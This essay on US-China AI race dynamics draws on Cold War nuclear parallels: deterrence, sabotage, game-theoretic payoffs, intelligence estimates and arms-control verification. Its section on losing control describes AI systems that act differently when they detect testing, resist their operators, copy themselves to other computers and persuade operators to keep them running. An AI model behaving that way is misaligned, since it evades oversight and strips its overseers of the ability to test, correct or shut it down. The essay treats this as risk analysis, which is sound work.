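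Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the danger of premature attacks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The pressure to act early would exist even with perfect information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, uses Fearon's theory that rational states fight mainly because they hide their strength and resolve, and because they can't bind themselves to a bargain. An American president could sincerely promise not to use superintelligence against China, but nobody could hold the United States to that promise once it had a decisive advantage, so China would do best to act while it still could. Delaney considers training the AI system itself to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a limit.

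Hendrycks and Khoja think this pressure is a reason to adopt MAIM. They argue that without agreed steps, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to preventive war. An escalation ladder that starts with small acts of sabotage gives both sides time to talk. The argument is reasonable if both sides interpret the small acts the same way, but Washington might mistake a Chinese cyberattack meant as a warning for the start of a war.

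It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to spread its computing over many sites or put it underground, and to rebuild what it loses. MIRI adds that developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them.

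Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury. Rivals could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and hardening everything would take money and time away from the race. These points are strong for the data centres of 2025, but they weaken if developers learn to train across many small sites. MIRI proposes moving the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them. Rivals could see that more easily, but it would mean giving up advanced AI for now.

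The most serious objection is that sabotaging a rival's AI project could start a war between nuclear powers. A 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Second-strike capability would then protect the leader's AI project, because fear of nuclear retaliation would deter the laggard from attacking the leader's data centres, just as it deters the leader from invading the laggard.

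Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive", and add that a government gains nothing by giving in, since it loses its project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that people in 1930 would have thought mutual assured destruction absurd. They also argue that MAIM would be useful against a state that refused to stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would reveal its intentions. This is a much more modest claim than saying that no state would try for dominance.

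RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the contest between the United States and China. In the simplest version, played once, both economies grow fastest if the two cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so both sabotage. The result resembles the war games that MIRI describes. Deterrence fails here because both sides carry out the threat. The real rivals will deal with each other many times, as the paper's later versions allow, so sabotage isn't inevitable. Still, the arrangement Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe may be a slower race with sabotage rather than a stable peace.

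Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did attack, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but rejecting any one of the three steps is enough to reject the argument.

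### When losing looks worse than catastrophe

Deterrence assumes that the threatened punishment looks worse than giving up the goal. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a race to AGI breaks this assumption. If the winner takes everything, both governments may know that the technology is unsafe and still fear the rival's success more. The article calls this the "suicide region". Each side has a reason to launch an unfinished system first, because a catastrophe would hurt everyone but only one side would enjoy supremacy. MIRI makes a related point about MAIM, that a delay is a small penalty compared with a chance of dominating the world.

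The Lowy argument follows if losing is fatal. In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range warheads but remained a superpower because it could still do terrible damage. If Fearon is right, either China or the United States could lose the AI race and still be too dangerous to conquer. Leaders who believed him would have much less reason to gamble, but those who expected the loser to lose its sovereignty might still gamble, even if that expectation was wrong.

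This suggests trying to make defeat less frightening, and some of MAIM's critics at RAND have proposed ways to do so. Nuclear planners speak of "riding out" an attack, meaning absorbing it before replying. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, as a way to avoid disaster whoever leads and however fast AI advances. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

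These proposals come closer to second-strike capability than MAIM does, because they are meant to reduce what an attacker or a country leading in AI could gain. They also conflict with MAIM, since a government can't make its data centres resilient and also keep them easy to sabotage. Their weakness is that a country behind in AI has to prepare for weapons that a rival's system hasn't invented yet, whereas engineers could describe the threat that Polaris and Minuteman were built to counter. The country can at least start with measures like the isolated nuclear command systems and spare communications that Fearon recommends, which would help against many of those weapons.

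## How does the risk of losing control of AI change the incentives to race?

The country that wins the AI race might not control the superintelligence it builds, although a government that fears losing usually imagines its rival in control. Unlike a warhead, which has no aims and stays where its owner puts it until somebody launches it, an advanced AI system acts on its own. Many researchers think it might pursue aims that its developer never intended and could not correct, which would harm the winning country along with everyone else.

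### Why a developer might lose control

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they score what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score is a poor measure of what the developers want, the system learns to score well in ways nobody intended. Even when the behaviour is right, many different aims could produce it. Developers see only the behaviour, so they might discover the real aim only when the system meets a situation that training did not cover. Tests before release can miss the problem because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently.

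An unintended aim matters more in a more capable system. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and much harder once someone switches the system off. A capable system could therefore have reason to resist its operators without being hostile to them. If it were much cleverer than they were, it might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it on.

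Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster as bad as permanently losing control. Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 review that nobody could be very confident either that the danger is large or that it does not exist.

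### The nearest nuclear parallels

In 1942 Edward Teller warned fellow physicists that an atomic explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole planet. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible because the fireball would lose heat faster than the reaction could supply it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his remark that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By contrast, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more, according to the LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026).

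Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the test confirmed it. There is no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AI system will escape control, and good behaviour by one system proves little about a more capable successor. Physicists also made mistakes, but a bomb's explosion still ended when its fuel ran out. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in March 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because physicists had overlooked a reaction in its lithium fuel. Fallout from the test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

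Nuclear accidents are a weaker parallel. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards detonation, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented it. Engineers could respond with better switches and locks, which a bomb could not try to get around as an AI system might. Most of the damage would also have fallen on the country that owned the bomb, so each government had reason to be careful whatever its rival did.

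The closest Cold War parallel to losing control of AI is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, because people deliberately gave a machine part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It entered service in 1985. If leaders activated it in a crisis and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. But Perimeter followed rules that its designers had written, and it had no goals that could lead it to resist being switched off.

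### A game with two countries

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, because one side can come out ahead in an arms race, whereas the winner in AI may be the AI itself. She compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how much danger a second runner adds and how bad it is to arrive second.

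A simple game puts numbers on these questions. Each of two countries either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 3, the value of slower and safer progress. A country that wins and keeps control of its AI gets 5, and its rival gets 0. If control is lost, both get −10. Let c be the chance of keeping control when one country races, and d the lower chance when both do. Two racers each win half the time. The average payoffs are then:

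- for a country that races alone, 5c − 10(1 − c), or 15c − 10
- for a country that holds back while its rival races, −10(1 − c), or 10c − 10
- for each of two racers, 2.5d − 10(1 − d), or 12.5d − 10

| | c = 0.95, d = 0.9 | c = 0.8, d = 0.7 | c = 0.5, d = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race alone | 4.25 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −0.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Both race | 1.25 | −1.25 | −5.6 |
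| Outcome | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both hold back |

When control is very likely (c = 0.95), racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does: 4.25 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1.25 instead of −0.5 against one that races. Both therefore race and get 1.25 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would do little here, so an agreement has to change the payoffs. It could impose a penalty that lowers a cheat's payoff by more than 1.25 on average, or it could make the winner share its gains. If the winner had to hand over slightly more than a quarter of its prize, racing against a rival that holds back would no longer beat mutual restraint.

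When control is doubtful (c = 0.8), racing alone brings a payoff of only 2, so neither country wants to break mutual restraint. But if its rival is already racing, a country does better by joining in than by holding back, so a race is also stable once it has started. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. Governments in this situation need reassurance about each other's restraint more than threats of punishment. A country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to do the same, so it doesn't need perfect information.

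When control is unlikely (c = 0.5), holding back is best whatever the rival does, so a government that understands the odds needs no treaty to restrain it. The danger is that a government misjudges the odds and races, which leaves its rival with a payoff of −5 even if the rival holds back. The sensible policy is to show the other side the evidence that control is unlikely.

In this game, a state does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint only if the chance of losing control is below about 13 per cent. Amodei and Musk's estimate of "10 per cent or more" could be above or below that threshold, and the 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues assume for a state that races is just above it. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell which game the United States and China are playing, and the payoffs are invented too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more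 general rule, setting the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero. If losing control is as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable only when the risk passes 50 per cent. If losing control is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

### If the rival is already racing

The prospect of a shared catastrophe may do nothing to stop a race that has begun. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the Lowy Institute's "suicide region". Each rival compares deploying now with waiting, but a catastrophe that harms both equally appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so making it worse deters neither of them.

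This works only if a second racer adds little danger. In the game above, racing is the better reply to a racing rival whenever d is more than 0.8 times c. If catastrophe depends on a single unknown, such as whether anyone can control superintelligence at all, a second racer adds no risk, so d equals c and racing is the better reply even when catastrophe is almost certain. But if each racer runs a separate risk of losing control, d is c × c, and holding back is the better reply whenever c is below 0.8.

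Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, makes the same distinction and illustrates the shared risk with two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles may as well light some too. Conitzer finds it hard to see how sensible people would end up in this situation unless they had formed the habit when only tiny candles were on sale. AI companies could have drifted into their position in the same way, by racing when models were weaker. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between fully shared and fully separate risks, which leaves Tan's conclusion possible but not inevitable.

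Tan also assumes that the race has started. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice before a race starts and find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the gains from being first. The two results are compatible, and together they imply that diplomacy is much more valuable before a race starts than after it has started.

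Fear of defeat makes restraint harder but does not rule it out. If a country thought a rival's victory was as bad as losing control, and so scored it −10 instead of 0, it would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone in the doubtful case. But it would have to be about 84 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, up from 43 per cent. Some Americans said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and officials who feel that way about AI will demand a great deal of proof that a rival is holding back.

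Despite the risk of losing control, a country that is behind may still gamble on racing, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When Roussel and colleagues let each country either race or pause, the leader often does best to pause while the laggard races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among players who fell behind, even though each player bore its own risk of ruin.

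### Does the argument for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman think the risk of losing control of AI changes the incentives to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence could overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival. A system that powerful would also be the worst one to lose control of. To get so far ahead before anyone could respond, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt.

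Their reasoning shows that the risk rises with the size of the prize, but not that it rises enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and in the game above the dilemma would remain if the risk rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. They also describe a case in which the United States would race. It believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent risk of Chinese dominance. They would hold back if an agreement could reduce China's chance to below 10 per cent.

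Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of racing together to 1 because a race leaves less time for safety work. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Other dangers would remain even if researchers solved the control problem, including war and the misuse of an obedient system. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because theft or sabotage could erase a lead, and because a country that loses control of its AI gains nothing from winning.

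Racing is then no longer better in every case. It ties with restraint if the rival holds back, but still beats it, 1 to 0, if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They do not say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, which they consider unrealistic.

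Companies are racing to develop AI, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't prove racing is in their interest, because people sometimes act against their own interests. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Racing may still be worthwhile, but anyone who uses the race to justify imposing risks on others has to show that it is.

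### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. Suppose a rival will race regardless and would keep control of its AI only half the time, while a more careful country would keep control 90 per cent of the time. If the careful country holds back, its expected payoff is −5. If it races and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −0.75, and the world's chance of keeping control rises from 50 to 70 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would also let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment.

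This depends on the rival racing regardless and on the careful country being more careful, and each side can believe it is the more careful one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind and Washington to care about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about safety.

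Another argument is that control may prove manageable. Researchers may need the most capable models to learn how to control them, and such models can do some of the research, so slowing their development might slow safety work. If c were 0.99 and d 0.98, two racers would get 2.25 each, not much less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Someone who valued restraint at only 2, because it delayed new medicines, would prefer that both countries race. Conitzer doubts that AI systems can take over the problem completely, because people would still have to get the final system right before handing the work to it.

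*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who points to a difference from nuclear weapons that favours racing. A country can build a bomb and never use it, but if superintelligence might escape or take over, building it amounts to using it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. That makes misplaced trust more dangerous than it was between two countries with missile submarines, but it doesn't make racing alone attractive when the risk of losing control is high.

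Loss of control also gives rivals a shared interest that most weapons did not, because no government gains if its rival's AI escapes. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way. This makes everyone safer if both countries are already racing, but it could tempt them to start if they are holding back out of fear. In the game, raising c from 0.8 to 0.95 and d from 0.7 to 0.9 makes mutual restraint unstable, so the countries move from no risk to a race with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

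## Can rivals tell how far ahead the other side is?

A country that will hold back only if its rival does the same needs to know what the rival is doing. So does a country that plans to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. During the Cold War, each superpower could learn a good deal about the other without the other's permission, because weapons leave physical evidence. Even so, the United States was badly wrong about Soviet missiles for nearly four years.

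### What tests revealed

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters that could catch radioactive dust. William Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, describes what followed. Radioactivity on the filters set off the 112th alert of a new detection system. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. More flights collected air samples, the US Navy tested rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and Britain sent up its own planes. From the debris, laboratories worked out that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August; the actual date was 29 August. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which probably stunned Stalin, who had hoped that secrecy would keep the Americans from speeding up their programme.

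The United States was much worse at forecasting the first Soviet atomic test than at detecting it. Analysts had named mid-1953 as the most probable date, and a CIA office repeated that date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. Scientists could learn from the debris what had happened, but Soviet security had hidden how close the factories were to producing a bomb.

A new missile also needs flight tests before anyone can rely on it, and those tests are hard to hide. According to the CIA's *The Diyarbakir Radar*, the Americans built a radar in eastern Turkey only to detect launches from a Soviet test range, but it turned out to provide the missiles' trajectories too. The Space Review reports that American monitors recorded 174 Soviet missile launches in 1964 and 1,045 in 1978. They also intercepted the signals that the missiles sent to Soviet engineers.

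In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's estimates, drafted a briefing on what the CIA could conclude from this evidence. The CIA was confident that it had detected virtually all successful Soviet long-range launches, and could work out a missile's range, guidance and probable warhead weight. But Kent called the evidence on how many missiles the Soviet Union had built and deployed "fragmentary and equivocal".

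### The missile gap

According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article from a CIA journal, American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957, so Sputnik surprised the public more than the government. It was harder to predict how many intercontinental missiles would follow the first, which had flown in August 1957. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) contains an internal review of the agency's predictions, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the estimate that corrected them, along with the Air Force's dissent.

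| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in about mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 |
| September 1961, all other agencies | 10 to 25 |
| Later count by historians | about 4 to 6 |

American analysts knew that they could not watch most of the places where Soviet missile sites might be, so they did not treat the lack of evidence for sites as evidence that there were none. They assumed that Soviet leaders would want a large force quickly. But Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first missiles, because they were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better type. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, also blames biased analysis and deceptive Soviet announcements for the overestimate. The United States reacted to the Soviet successes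 of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen weapons programmes at once. Later evidence showed that the missile gap favoured the Americans.

The evidence came mainly from aerial and satellite photographs. U-2 aircraft photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where intercontinental missiles were most likely to be. They could recognise launch sites because they resembled the installations at the Soviet test range. Each site took more than eighteen months to build, so a satellite that missed one could photograph it on a later pass. According to the CIA review, the agency could keep an accurate count from then on.

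### What a training run shows from outside

AI rivals face nearly the opposite problem from Cold War rivals. Americans could track a Soviet missile test but could not see how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. Anyone can see an AI company release a model, but outsiders can't see the company train or test it.

A training run produces a file, without any flash or fallout. It uses a great deal of electricity, but the same data centre also does so when answering customers' questions. Even a large run takes up only a small share of the world's AI computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so roughly 25,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the run would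 use about 1/800 of that capacity.

Companies may also keep their strongest models internal for months. According to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published charts in December 2026 that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A ranking of public models can therefore be a few months out of date, which is about as long as the leads it is meant to measure.

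### A threshold that nobody may recognise

Even a government with a well-placed spy might not know when a rival had reached superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's essay on AI and deterrence argues that nobody will have an equivalent of the 1949 filters, because there may be no single moment to detect. Truman's scientists were answering a yes-or-no question, and some senior officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. The essay predicts that people will only gradually accept that superintelligence exists, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence, and that neither side will know for certain when AI has begun to improve itself in a loop.

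Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain about it. A foreign intelligence service with only part of the same evidence would probably do worse.

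METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. The facts that would show a rival how far ahead Anthropic is might also help the rival catch up. Counting Soviet missile silos did not create this problem, because it taught Americans nothing about how to build a missile.

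### DeepSeek and the compute estimates

Rivals have already misjudged each other's progress in AI. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors had just concluded that a Chinese company could build a strong model with much less computing power than they had thought. The Modern War Institute's essay cites this shock and Sputnik as evidence that a rival's progress is hard to judge.

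But much of the information was public. In December 2024 DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model underlying R1. The company reported that the final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. As with Sputnik, the evidence had been available before most people drew the conclusion. Outsiders could not check how many chips DeepSeek had altogether, though. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said he understood that it had about 50,000 H100s, which American export rules barred it from buying.

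Outsiders have also been wrong about American companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In early 2025, Anthropic had told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

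In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind some Claude Opus models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. He had based his estimate partly on the profit Anthropic probably makes on each answer it sells, and estimating that profit requires several guesses about the model's size and how efficiently it runs. He also pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the largest could have used more. Kaplan was speaking only for Anthropic, and estimates for other companies may be more accurate.

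Analysts got the missile gap and the compute estimates wrong in a similar way. They saw an impressive product and assumed that a large programme lay behind it. But overcounting missiles made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, while overestimating how much compute a good model needs makes a rival with few chips look further behind than it is. The second error helps explain why DeepSeek came as a shock.

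Even a correct figure for compute would be only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of time, so it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

### What rivals can see

AI companies reveal more to their rivals than missile designers did. A Chinese engineer can buy access to a new American model and test it within minutes of its release, whereas Soviet engineers could not test a Minuteman missile. American researchers can study Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. Companies also learn what their competitors can do from published papers and from employees who change jobs.

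Money and buildings are also hard to hide. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to $433 million for the whole of 2023 and to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Satellites can photograph data centres as they once photographed missile silos, and analysts can estimate a site's electricity use from its cooling equipment, then use that to estimate the number of chips. These methods show how much computing a company or country could do, but they can't distinguish training from ordinary business. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced American frontier developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute, so most of the computing capacity that satellites can detect has little to do with frontier development.

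The United States kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret throughout the Cold War. In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI published measurements of how its models, including an unreleased one, had improved since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan's post was Anthropic's reply. Anthropic still says, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs", but it has begun to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its compute.

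Each country can see different things about the other. Americans can examine the parameters of the best published Chinese models but know less about China's chips, some of which are smuggled. Chinese analysts can read about American spending and find American data centres on a map, but they can't examine the parameters of the leading American models unless someone steals them. In both cases public evidence establishes a minimum, because a released model shows that its developer can do at least that much.

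### Why a benchmark score is weaker than a missile count

Launchers are alike enough to add up, so a country with twenty can fire twice as many missiles at once as a country with ten. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI works this way. Unlike a one-degree rise in temperature, a one-point gain on a benchmark need not be the same amount of improvement each time. Scores can rank models, but they can't show whether a five-point lead is large or small.

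Different measures can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with a broad capability score that Anthropic adapted from an Epoch AI index.

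| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but the third-best capability score. The other three have almost the same loss but very different scores, because OpenAI improved o1 and o3 through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss does not measure. Outsiders also cannot tell which of the two companies is ahead by comparing their loss curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

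Even the shapes of these trends are hard to interpret. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but the models' measured capabilities have not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). METR testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

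Missile counts had faults too. From 1970 a single American Minuteman III could carry three warheads, so the number of launchers no longer showed how many targets a country could hit. But each side could watch the other's flight tests, see a missile release several warheads, and correct its count. To correct a benchmark score, a rival would need to know how much computing the developer allowed per task and whether the model had been trained on similar questions, and it usually has to take the developer's word for both.

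### What governments do with poor estimates

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The model assumes that teams calculate calmly from known odds, but governments may not. Sherman Kent of the CIA wrote in 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet missiles, but that the threat was too serious for the agency to decline. Critics and defenders of the administration then publicly used the estimates to support comparisons with American plans.

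*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two governments could read the same uncertain evidence differently and go to war, each expecting to win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The Modern War Institute's essay notes that uncertainty about the nuclear balance might push governments to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but it also gives a government that doubts its own advantage less reason to strike first. An arms buildup and more spying seem more likely in a country that fears falling behind for good, since it would expect its position to get worse while it waited for better evidence.

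Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more, but what they publish may mislead, as Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about his missiles did. An AI company has reason to sound advanced to investors and harmless to regulators. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published are the companies' own figures, and a rival government can't check them by satellite, as the United States did with Soviet missile claims.

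## Could limits on AI be verified as limits on missiles were?

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did much of this checking with satellites and spies, but they first had to agree on what to check and how much doubt they could accept. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often treat as one. In the first, IAEA inspectors look inside a country to see whether it is turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. In the second, arms control, rivals check whether each other's forces match what they agreed. A limit on AI training would need both, because Washington and Beijing would have to watch each other as well as their own companies.

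### How much doubt is acceptable?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, as Mark Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union wanted few of them because inspectors could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

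American opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests could point out that a country might cheat by exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which makes the ground shake much less. In 1966 American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome and weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. Supporters could reply that the scientists had used a small explosive in a cavity made by an earlier blast, and that a country hiding a large test would have had to dig its cavity in secret.

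Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same dispute over AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare, and let each other monitor, any training run above a set number of operations. The two countries would have to decide how large an undeclared run the monitors must catch, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run that a developer splits among several sites. Engineers can estimate what a given system would miss, but they can't tell a government whether that is acceptable, and anyone who wants the talks to fail can always describe another way to cheat.

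Governments might also tolerate less doubt about compliance with limits on AI. One secret underground test would have done little to change the balance between two countries that already had thousands of warheads. If a single training run could give its owner a decisive lead, missing one would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

### The launchers of 1972 and the warheads on top

When the two governments agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union again refused to admit inspectors because it feared espionage, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The negotiators therefore limited what satellites could see. Satellites could not detect spare missiles in warehouses or warheads inside a nose cone, but they could see concrete silos, which took more than a year to build and could not be moved. The agreement froze land-based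 launchers at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,600 on the Soviet side, and capped launch tubes in submarines. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

The SALT I Interim Agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 of its 1,054 silos. This raised the number of warheads from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union followed with the SS-18, which eventually carried up to ten warheads in each of 308 silos.

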